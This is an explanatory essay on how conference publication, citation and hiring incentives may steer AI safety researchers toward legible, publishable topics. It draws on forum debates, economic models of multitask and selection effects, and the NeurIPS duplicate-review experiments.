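# How publication and career incentives affect what AI safety researchers study

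## The claim and the institutions it concerns

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. That harm ranges from a chatbot's bad medical advice to catastrophe, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Much of the research takes place within machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems by fitting them to data. Researchers in that field earn citations by publishing at a few large conferences, and their papers and citations bring them jobs and grants. Many people in AI safety believe these rewards draw safety researchers toward topics that mainstream machine learning researchers know how to judge, and away from questions about catastrophe.

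Simon Skade stated the belief plainly in a March 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He was replying to *The role of academia in AI Safety* (PabloAMC, 2022), which urged readers to turn AI safety into a respected academic field with more peer-reviewed papers. Skade argued that academia rewards the wrong work. Because researchers have to publish, he wrote, they "focus on what you can do with current ML systems" and neglect longer-term work with less certain results. He added that they pick subproblems they can solve quickly when they should be trying to understand the core difficulties. He used the verb "goodhart" for this, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.

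Skade's complaint rests on both an observation about incentives and a forecast about technology. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, to differ a lot from the systems of 2022. He therefore thought that work on aligning the 2022 systems, which means making them pursue what their designers or users intend, would help little. PabloAMC thought deep learning was the only visible path to AGI. Someone who agrees with PabloAMC could accept Skade's account of publishing incentives and still see little harm in them.

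### How a career in machine learning works

Conference papers are the main measure of achievement in machine learning, as journal articles are in most sciences. Three large general conferences carry the most weight: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

A paper usually appears first as a preprint, a version that its authors post publicly before any review, mostly on the website arXiv. Colleagues may read and cite it the same week. The authors also submit it to a conference without their names, because review is double blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. NeurIPS asks authors to write about their own earlier work in the third person. Several reviewers score the paper, an area chair (a more senior researcher) weighs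 the scores and recommends a decision, and the program chairs settle the list. This process takes months. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) sets a deadline of May 6 for full papers and a decision date of September 24.

The main track of NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That round had 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs (NeurIPS, 2025). Safety papers go into the same pool as papers on topics such as image generation. The organizers try to match each paper with people who know its topic, but there are few such people for a small topic.

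Researchers usually revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. ICML's deadline falls in winter, NeurIPS's in spring and ICLR's in autumn, so a student whose project takes three years, and may still fail, passes about nine deadlines with nothing to submit. This is what Skade's remark about quick subproblems means in practice.

After a paper is accepted, it may gain citations, which are references to it in later papers. A researcher's citation count depends on the quality of the work and on how many other people are writing about the same topic. Committees rely on such numbers partly because the field produces more papers than anyone can read. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A committee with hundreds of applicants from a field of that size favors legible work, meaning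 work whose quality outsiders can judge by familiar signs such as a benchmark result, an accepted paper or a citation count.

Publications matter throughout an academic career. A paper helps an applicant get into a PhD program. The student works under an advisor, often on a topic for which the advisor holds a grant, and leaves with several papers to show to universities and companies. A new professor needs grants to pay students, the people who award the grants look at publications, and the students write the papers that support the next application. A commenter under the forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* argued that students and advisors both want to publish in established venues, and that serious AI venues rarely accept a paper unless it demonstrates that something works or uses theory to explain something people have already observed. The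 commenter offered this as cynical opinion with little data behind it. If it is right, safety questions about systems that do not exist yet are at a disadvantage, because nobody can show that a solution works on those systems or observe behavior to explain.

Other outlets ease some of the system's constraints. Workshops are short events attached to a conference. They take less finished papers, which count for less on a résumé. Their organizers choose the theme, so a small topic can find an audience there before the main conference has many reviewers for it. Workshop slots are also limited, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 102 of 454 valid proposals. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* review papers on a rolling schedule, so papers have no submission deadline but still go through review. NeurIPS (2026) will allow 88 journal papers to be presented at this year's conference,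 64 of them from *Transactions*.

On the Alignment Forum and its linked site LessWrong, researchers post without formal review, and other alignment researchers argue with them in the comments. The reward is standing among those researchers, which counts for little with a computer science department's hiring committee. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, would-be members of the Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

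### Who employs safety researchers

In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger (2023), an AI professor at the University of Montreal, sorts the field into people in academia, those at the companies that build large models, and everyone else. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong and effective altruism are prominent in the last group. This group needs splitting again, because staff of nonprofit organizations and individuals who live on grants are rewarded differently.

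University researchers face the full set of incentives: papers, citations, degrees, tenure and public grants. In exchange, they can choose their own questions, within the limits of their funding, but they have lower pay and less equipment than researchers at AI companies. Transformer put the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and the hardware needed to train a leading model in 2025 at more than 100,000 specialized processors. Professors usually cannot study the strongest models from the inside, even if conferences would reward that work.

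At companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a researcher's salary does not depend on conference decisions, though an accepted paper still helps an employee who may want to leave. The company also has a say over what gets published. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get through it. This kind of review is also a publication incentive, and it can discourage work on catastrophic risk for reasons unrelated to academic taste. It is unclear from one person's account how common this is.

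Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research depend mainly on donors, many of them with ties to effective altruism. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving mainly funds. These donors already care about catastrophe and can judge a blog post for themselves. Speed matters more to their staff. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field. Nonprofit staff therefore have less reason than professors to try to get papers accepted, unless their funders start counting papers.

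Independent researchers live on grants or on fellowships that last weeks or months. They have no tenure clock, and in principle they have the most freedom to choose what they study. But they are also the researchers who most often apply to people who don't know them. A commenter under Krueger's post thought it hard for early-career researchers to be taken seriously without some record that others can easily assess, especially if they lack a PhD. Competition adds to the pressure. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. So a newcomer with no university post may feel more pressure to publish a conference paper than a salaried company scientist who already has many.

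### Four steps from rewards to catastrophe

Four separate assertions lie between "researchers must publish" and "the world is less safe":

1. **Rewards differ by topic.** For the same skill and effort, some safety topics yield more papers, citations, jobs and grants than others.
2. **Researchers respond, or the rewards select among them.** People notice the difference and act on it, or else those on the poorly rewarded topics drop out.
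3. **The mix of topics moves.** The field as a whole studies something different from what it would study if rewards were even.
4. **The move makes catastrophe harder to prevent.** What researchers neglect matters more than what they do in its place.

The two halves of the second assertion are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence. In a *response effect*, a researcher changes topic because the rewards differ. In a *selection effect*, researchers on better-rewarded topics are more likely to stay in the field, without anyone changing topic.

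A hypothetical example shows how strong selection can be. Suppose 100 people finish PhDs in AI safety, 50 in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models) and 50 in agent foundations (the mathematical and conceptual study of how goal-directed agents reason and what could make them safe). If 40% of the interpretability graduates and 10% of the others find research posts, 20 and 5 people remain, and interpretability's share of the group rises from half to four fifths. Yet all 25 could truthfully say that career pressure didn't change their topic. Interviews with working researchers will therefore miss a selection effect, while records of who left can reveal it. The two effects also call for different remedies. Urging people to follow their own judgment might weaken a response effect, but it does nothing for someone who did that and then found no job.

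Any of the four assertions can be true while the next is false. For example, rewards can be unequal without changing what researchers study. The title of Growiec's *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* makes his view of the rewards clear, but he still works mostly on the promises and threats of advanced AI. He is a professor of economics who came to the subject from growth theory, and he recently co-wrote a paper on existential risk and economic growth. His case is limited evidence, because he works in economics and a professor risks less by persisting than a second-year student does, but it shows that a researcher can see the penalty and carry on.

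Researchers can also respond to incentives without changing what they study. In the comments on PabloAMC's post, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, he suspected the university would happily take the money, spend it on whatever its professors would have been doing anyway, and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs.

The mix of topics can also change without anyone switching topics or quitting, because newcomers bring their own. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds that safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three big conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, mostly through researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. A fall in an older topic's share may therefore not mean that the people who worked on it have left it.

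Finally, the mix of research topics might shift without doing damage. Mainstream conferences like robustness, the ability of a system to keep working under noise or attack. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* counts robustness research as safety work even when the researchers have never thought about catastrophe. It bases its case on the "mid-term safety hypothesis" that at least some work on current systems will transfer to the alignment of AGI. The same post points to transparency, which gives people more direct access to a system's goals and properties. Transparency was fashionable in academia and was also a core mechanism in 6 of 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had summarized. If work on current systems transfers that well, a field that drifts toward publishable topics could lose little. But the weak form of the hypothesis claims only that *some*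 work will transfer, which leaves open whether the neglected questions would have been worth more.

### Why the claim is disputed

Some safety researchers see the pressure to publish as a benefit. PabloAMC conceded to Skade that academics would do some goodharting, but argued that the field would still be better off than it was then, when it could hardly measure progress. Writing a paper forces researchers to state a concrete problem and solution. Krueger makes the opposite complaint to Skade's. Non-academic safety researchers had told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy to learn. He concluded, half-jokingly, that their funding should depend on legible outputs. One commenter replied that thousands of people already work under that condition, so a dozen more would change little. Another warned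 that some forum writers mistake their work for progress when peer reviewers would quickly find it half thought out, or a duplicate of work the writers had never heard of.

Standards also bring people in, because a field with recognizable papers is easier to join. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the community worried about existential risk as "very fringe". In the thread under PabloAMC's post, Jaime Sevilla proposed that the safety community build the equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that gave computer vision a common target, and leave academics to build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network that won it in 2012. Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at solving well-defined problems. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, had been well defined for two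 years, and that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. Sevilla answered that university researchers had produced most of the important advances in interpretability more broadly.

The harder disagreement is over whether anyone can divide the problem of catastrophic risk into pieces that a conference would accept without losing the part that matters. Lukas Gloor, another participant, objected that concrete problems simplified too far from the real one would only mislead people about its difficulty. PabloAMC agreed that this was a danger but thought that researchers often know where to stop simplifying. A later reply in *The role of academia in AI Safety* was more pessimistic, arguing that in a field that has not yet settled on its basic approach, whoever simplifies the problem usefully may already have solved the hardest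 part.

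## Models of how publication rewards could change what safety researchers study

Some models, mostly from economics, describe how researchers respond to rewards. Others, mostly from the study of scientific methods, describe how rewards affect which researchers succeed. Both kinds can show how much a modest difference in rewards could shift research topics, and under what conditions, but they cannot establish what safety researchers actually do.

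### Dividing time between measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was the controversy over paying schoolteachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Economists' standard model included only one task, so it could not represent the critics' concern.

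In the multitask model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees a noisy signal of effort on some of the tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to that signal. When the burden of working depends only on total effort, an extra hour on one task makes further hours on the others more burdensome. A bonus then increases the worker's total effort and shifts it toward the task that earns the bonus.

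Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner hiring a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail or good advice, and the job is worth nothing without them. They assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will do some without a bonus. On a flat wage, the contractor doesn't mind how that effort is split and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed and the job is worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

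For a researcher, the measured task is producing papers and earning citations. The unmeasured task might be working out whether a method would still work in a far more capable system, or spending a year learning that a promising plan is unsound. The prediction about where effort goes applies here too, but the advice about contracts does not carry over directly, because many committees and funders together set the reward for papers and none can remove it alone.

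Many safety researchers also differ from the contractor in that they care about the unmeasured task for its own sake. A simple variant of the model allows for this. Let a researcher split one unit of time between publishable work *m* and unmeasured work *u*, so that *m* + *u* = 1, and let the payoff be *a*√*m* + *b*√*u*. The square roots mean that the first month on either kind of work brings more than the tenth. The number *a* stands for what papers bring to a career. The number *b* stands for what the researcher gets from the other work, such as the conviction that it matters and the respect of a few colleagues. At the best split, an extra hour brings the same return on both sides:

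*a* / (2√*m*) = *b* / (2√*u*), which gives *m* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the researcher spends half the time on publishable work. If papers become twice as valuable to a career and the researcher cares about the unmeasured work as much as before, the share rises to 80%. At three times their original value, it reaches 90%.

The harm done by such a shift depends on how much each kind of work is worth to everyone else. Suppose that value also grows with the square root of the effort spent on each kind. If both kinds matter equally, moving from an even split to 80:20 loses about 5% of the total value. If the unmeasured work matters three times as much, the loss is about 21%. If the publishable work matters twice as much, the move gains about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the harm from the same shift in topics can vary.

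In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus also depends on whether effort on one kind of work makes the other harder or easier. If it makes the other harder, the two are substitutes, and the employer should pay a smaller bonus on the measured one. If it makes the other easier, they are complements, and the employer should pay a larger bonus because it brings more of both. PabloAMC treats them as complements in defending peer review, arguing that writing a paper makes researchers state a concrete problem, while Skade's complaint assumes they are substitutes. Probably both happen. Spending a month tuning a method to beat a benchmark takes time from other work, but making an argument precise enough for a hostile reviewer may well improve it.

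Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that, even when two workers are identical, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, and should offer strong incentives only to the first. For AI safety, this would mean it is better for some researchers to publish and others to do work that nobody judges by publication than for everyone to do some of each.

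The economist George Akerlof makes a similar argument about his own field in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020). He argues that economics rewards "hard" work and penalizes "soft" work, so economists ignore important topics that are difficult to approach in a hard way. In slides from an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission* (2017), he calls this a multitasking problem, in which the rewards draw attention to problems that are easy to pursue. Akerlof's "hard" work uses simple models and statistical analysis, so it is easy to judge. Alignment researchers use "hard problems" to mean those that nobody knows how to start on, which would usually be soft in Akerlof's terms.

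Akerlof also blames selection into the profession, since people who enjoy hardness for its own sake are more likely to become economists. If the same is true of machine learning, some of the filtering happens before anyone writes a paper. He proposes more tolerant norms for publication and promotion, which amounts to lowering *a* relative to *b*.

### Who stays in the field

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) says he believes that most AI safety researchers are like the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He mostly takes this as given, linking to other posts for the argument, and focuses on why researchers would behave this way. He gives the most weight to selection.

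In one thought experiment, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each have a short grant or a place in a training program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is difficult, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. In another version, she keeps trying until she burns out or her funders correctly see that she has nothing to show. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob is producing something, but very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

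Nobody in Wentworth's story has to publish at a conference, because a blog post or a piece of software could also serve as Bob's tangible output. If Wentworth is right, a field that abandoned peer review but kept short grants would still lose researchers like Alice.

Conferences add a threshold, and thresholds can magnify differences between topics. The earlier example of interpretability and agent foundations graduates assumed a fourfold gap in who found research posts, but a hiring rule can produce a much wider one. Suppose half of a cohort works on topics where each project has a 0.6 chance of becoming an accepted paper, and the other half on topics where the chance is 0.2. Everyone completes eight projects, and a job requires at least four accepted papers. Under a binomial distribution, the chance of qualifying is 82.6% for the first group and 5.6% for the second, a nearly fifteenfold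 difference. The first group therefore goes from 50% of the cohort to 94% of those who qualify for a job, although nobody switched topics.

The result depends on how many papers a job requires. If it requires three, about 95% of the first group and 20% of the second get through, and the first group ends up with 82% of the field. If it requires five, about 59% and 1% get through, and the first group's share rises to 98%. More competition for jobs would therefore narrow the field's topics even if reviewers' tastes stayed the same.

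Several things would weaken this effect in practice. Hiring committees might know that papers on a given topic are rare and adjust for it, and some donors hire people who have no papers. A student with one paper after five projects may also notice the poor odds and change topic, which turns part of the selection effect into a response effect. But the selection can repeat. If the researchers who remain train the next cohort and their students take up topics in the same proportions, that cohort starts at 94% and finishes at 99.5%.

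Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated labs that inherit their research habits from successful labs. The model is mainly about how rigorously labs work, and their only choice about what to study is whether to test a new hypothesis or repeat an old test. There are 100 labs, each with an effort level between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Labs can always publish positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones. In every round, the oldest of ten randomly drawn labs closes, and the most successful of another ten founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's habits with occasional small random changes.

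The labs start at effort 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. By the model's formulas, such a lab begins a study in about 63% of rounds and gets positive results from 12.5% of its new hypotheses. A lab at minimum effort begins a study every round and gets positive results from 68% of its new hypotheses, so it publishes nearly nine times as many papers. About 88% of its positive results are false, compared with 36% for the careful lab. Over a million rounds, the careless labs' habits spread and became dominant, although no lab cheated or thought about its career. Replication slowed the decline in effort, but effort still fell to the minimum when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication took away 100 times the reward a lab had received for the original paper.

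Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that figure did not improve despite repeated calls for better practice. They concede that they cannot tell from this record whether scientists were deliberately exploiting the system or honestly doing their best with methods it had favored.

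*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reported a new version of the simulation, which its programmer wrote from the published description before looking at the original code. Nearly all the results matched, except where a bug in the original had ignored each lab's own inclination to replicate and always used the starting value. With the bug fixed, labs first shifted to replication, because in the model a lab can publish a replication whatever its result. After about 730,000 rounds nearly every study was a replication. By then effort had fallen so far that tests of new hypotheses usually came out positive, so labs went back to them. The original conclusion about effort still held. The corrected run is more informative about topic choice than the original, because its labs move to whatever is easiest to publish at the time.

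Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* that this selection requires only bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, and numerical measures that people can exploit to get through them. The growth in applications to MATS suggests that safety research has the bottlenecks. For topics to evolve as methods do, students must also inherit their advisors' topics. This is plausible in a university lab, where the advisor holds the grant, but less so in a field with many newcomers from elsewhere. A constant inflow of people with their own interests would limit the drift toward 99.5%.

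### Turning away from hard problems

Wentworth does not think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers moving toward easy work before anyone has judged them. His third character, Carol, is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that tampered sensors hide the failures she would need to learn from, and briefly wonders whether she could manage without accurate feedback. When she can't see how to begin after a few seconds, she turns back to something easier and finds a justification afterward. She may add an assumption that makes the problem tractable, say that partial progress is useful, or hope that near-term AI systems will do the difficult part. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether her work bears on the real problem, because the people around her behave as if it does.

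Carol would flinch even without a hiring committee to impress. If her flinch is the main cause, reducing the pressure to publish would change little, and who enters the field would matter more. Wentworth therefore wants to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see ways to make progress where others see none, and to give them a community mostly separate from the existing one. He blames the field's current state on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs.

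One review below the post said it was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS training program. A commenter with figures from MATS said undergraduates made up only about 20% of participants in the last four or so programs. Another commenter doubted that the flinch happens at all, since people in these circles win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Someone replied that it certainly does, and that five years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to earn a living.

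Employers may also choose among ideas before they choose whom to hire. In another of Wentworth's sketches, the head of an AI company meets two prominent safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing toward AGI. The other's views leave a little room for racing, so the company adopts a simplified version of them that is even more favorable to racing. Researchers who join later find the agenda already settled. The rewards in this sketch are salaries and access to models, and conference reviewers play no part.

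### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

In these models, researchers adapt to fixed publication standards. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the standards change too. They are worried about software that writes or reviews entire papers, but people can also adopt every strategy in the model.

An author chooses between acceptance-oriented research, which is designed around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, which is less certain to be recognized. A reviewer chooses between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on easily judged signs of merit such as presentation and a familiar experimental structure. Among both authors and reviewers, the choice that brings greater rewards becomes more common.

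In the paper's illustrative example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while proxy reviewers accept 45% and 65% respectively. An author gains 1 from an acceptance and loses 0.2 by producing an exploratory paper or 0.1 by producing an acceptance-oriented one. If *y* is the share of proxy reviews, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is 0.4*y* − 0.1. Authors therefore start to switch to it once *y* passes one quarter, when most reviews are still careful. Reviewers prefer proxy reviewing once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented, because those authors add to the reviewing load.

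The community then settles into one of two stable states. Either everybody explores and reviews carefully, or nobody does. The acceptance rate is 65% in both, so a count of accepted papers would not distinguish them. Which state is better depends on how much an acceptance-oriented paper is assumed to be worth relative to an exploratory one. This assumption does not affect anyone's behavior in the model. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 of an exploratory one, the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second. If it is worth 1.2, the second state is better, at 0.78.

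Getting out of the poor state takes a large intervention. In the example, the venue can do it by guaranteeing careful review, at its own expense, for more than 75% of submissions, or by giving careful reviewers a reward above 0.2. A temporary reward of 0.3 also worked when 80% of authors and 80% of reviewers followed the poor practices at the start, but the community slid back if the reward ended before 43 units of model time. When acceptance-oriented authors could write two papers for every exploratory one, the good state was no longer stable, even if all reviewers were careful. This matters if AI makes papers easier to produce.

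Liu and colleagues describe this as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any particular conference. Exploratory work is also not the same as work on catastrophic risk, since someone could write an acceptance-oriented paper about deceptive AI. The mechanism is relevant to safety research because history matters. A small topic could stay small because few reviewers have learned to judge it, even though the same rules would sustain it once it was established.

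### When solving a recognized problem speeds up deployment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on the alignment forums, extends the argument, suggesting that a preference for legible problems may do active harm. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers understand it, a slightly different sense from the one that applies to a résumé. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a problem they understand is unsolved, but they may well go ahead despite an illegible problem because they don't see it. Solving a legible problem would therefore bring the deployment of very powerful AI closer and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

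As an invented example, suppose researchers will solve the last legible problem in five years and the last illegible one in eight. Leaders deploy once the legible problems are solved, so deployment comes after five years, with three years of necessary work left. If more people work on legible problems and finish in four years, deployment comes after four, with four years of work left. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value in terms of existential risk. Dai also argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution.

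Dai also thinks that problems leaders cannot see are likely to be invisible to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected. If so, publication rewards push researchers toward the work that he thinks might be harmful. In the time-splitting example, publishable work would then have a value near or below zero, and raising its share of time from 50% to 80% would reduce total value by far more than 21%.

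Dai's argument depends on whether open problems affect when AI is deployed. One respondent argued that alignment is already legible to elites, who ignore it because of power seeking, the economy and the arms race, and would stop ignoring it only if it became cheap. If competition sets the deployment date regardless of open problems, extra work on legible problems does not bring it forward, and Dai's main objection to that work no longer applies. The respondent also argued that once an illegible problem becomes widely known, people will use the research to make AI more capable, so Dai's advice amounts to the old advice to pick research that helps safety more than capability.

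Dai himself presents a counterargument from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. In Dai's paraphrase, Christiano argues that solving a legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. Aligning current models may build the knowledge and skills needed to align much stronger ones. Dai would ask whether other, less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. He doesn't estimate how often legible work is a necessary first step, and his comparison assumes that the two kinds of problem are equally tractable, which is seldom true.

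### What data could refute

These mechanisms can operate together, and most of them lead to the same visible outcome, a field full of publishable work. They imply different things for individual careers and institutions.

| Mechanism | What records should show if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask response | The same person changes topics when the rewards change, for example after tenure or a move to an employer that ignores papers | Researchers keep the same mix of topics through such changes |
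| Selection | People on topics with few papers leave more often, and those who stay rarely switch | Departure rates are the same across topics for people of similar ability |
| Flinching | Newcomers drift to easier problems even with secure funding and no need for papers | People with that freedom mostly stay on the hard problems |
| Author–reviewer feedback | Venues with the same rules settle into different, lasting patterns, and short reforms fade | Topics return to the same mix wherever a venue starts |
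| Dai's legibility argument | Companies hold back systems while recognized problems remain open and release them soon after solutions appear | Release dates take no notice of which problems researchers have solved |

Comparing people of similar ability is hard. If stronger students choose the topics that produce more papers, the records would look like selection by topic even if there were none, because those students would survive more often on any topic. The tenure comparison has a similar weakness, because people's interests also change as they age and ten years of work on a topic builds skills that make it hard to leave.

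### Whether the easy problems are the right ones

Even clear evidence of selection would not settle whether the field had gone wrong. Wentworth says that under his model it is entirely possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on. A critical review below his post goes further and calls much of what he describes correct prioritization by tractability. For example, a project with a 1% chance of solving a problem worth 10 has an expected value of 0.1, while a project with a 30% chance of solving a problem worth 1 has an expected value of 0.3. In that case, a funder would be right to back Bob's easier problem over Alice's harder one, and the market for papers would be leading researchers to the right problems.

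That calculation fails if the lesser problem is worth nothing, as in the streetlight joke, where the keys are in the park and no amount of searching under the lamp will find them. One commenter in the thread proposed testing whether easy work has lasting value by asking if it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed along the way. By that test, the commenter thought most work on aligning current models was worthless, but rated interpretability much higher because, with ten times more time, it might plausibly handle the core problems of alignment. Interpretability is also quite publishable, so even someone who largely accepts the complaint can think some publishable topics are more valuable than others.

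The alignment researcher Leo Gao drew a comparison with the history of AI. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow imitation that avoided the true problem of meaning, and their position became harder to defend as the networks improved. Work that seems to avoid a problem can turn out to help solve it. But according to another comment in the same exchange, many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. These examples support both sides, because the approach that critics called superficial worked, but academics were slow to recognize it.

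Persisting with hard problems can also waste researchers' effort. A commenter guessed that researchers had historically lost about as much by sticking with unproductive agendas as by choosing problems because they were easy to study, and observed that theorists cannot agree on which problems are the core ones. Christiano, for example, once published 27 points of disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If most people's lists of core problems are wrong, a field full of researchers as determined as Alice might spend decades on questions that turn out not to matter, without any results that would reveal the mistake.

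Settling this would take a measure of value that does not depend on papers or current opinion. The thread contains one proposal, in which forecasters would predict how much the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations, will like a piece of research when asked five years later. Donors who trust MIRI would then fund whatever scored above average. Donors who prefer work on current models would have no reason to use these forecasts.

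## Experiments and studies on what conference reviewers reward

Some safety topics may be harder to publish than others, depending on how reviewers make their decisions. Two randomized experiments at NeurIPS measured how much those decisions depend on chance. The evidence about what reviewers prefer is less direct, and comes from medical grant proposals, the wording of successful papers, and attempts to classify reviewers' comments on rejected papers.

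### Two committees judging the same papers

In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as program chairs in 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They picked 10% of papers at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, whom they split at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know that others were reviewing the same papers. Authors learned of the duplication just before the first reviews arrived, and the chairs told them to respond to each set of reviews separately.

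At that point, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and exactly one committee accepted another 203, so the committees disagreed on 23.0%. On average, a committee accepted 22.7% of its papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The actual disagreement rate was therefore about a third lower than random selection would produce.

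| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A disagreement rate of 23% sounds modest partly because two committees that each reject most papers will agree on many of them anyway. To researchers whose papers were accepted, it matters more that the other committee would have rejected about half of those papers.

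Some accounts of the 2014 experiment give a higher figure. John Langford, a machine learning researcher, wrote in Communications of the ACM that a second committee would have rejected about 60% of the accepted papers. He used the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22%. If two committees each accept 22 of every 100 papers and disagree on 26, each rejects 13 of the 22 that the other accepts, or 59%. The acceptance rate among the duplicated papers was about 25%, and using that rate lowers the figure to about half.

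The 2021 disagreement rate of 23.0% counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. Area chairs had marked some papers as ones that could move up or down a category, and counting those near misses as agreement lowers the original rate to 16.0%. After committee members saw the other committee's reviews, they described the paper as borderline in 48% of survey responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

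Making the conference more selective would have made its choices more arbitrary. If it had taken only the papers recommended for its two highest categories, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence revisited their own experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. They found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their later citations. This is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems, because accepted papers all scored fairly well and small differences between their scores may mean little.

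### Why noisy review rewards volume

Randomness in review can make several quick projects a better route to acceptance than one slow one. If review were perfectly consistent, one excellent paper would always get in and six mediocre ones never would. But when two committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, the second accepted about 50% of the papers the first had accepted and about 15% of those it had rejected. At those rates, the excellent paper has a 50% chance of getting in, and the chance that at least one of the six mediocre papers gets in is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. If the author submits each paper up to three times, the excellent paper yields 0.88 acceptances on average and the six mediocre ones yield 2.3 in total.

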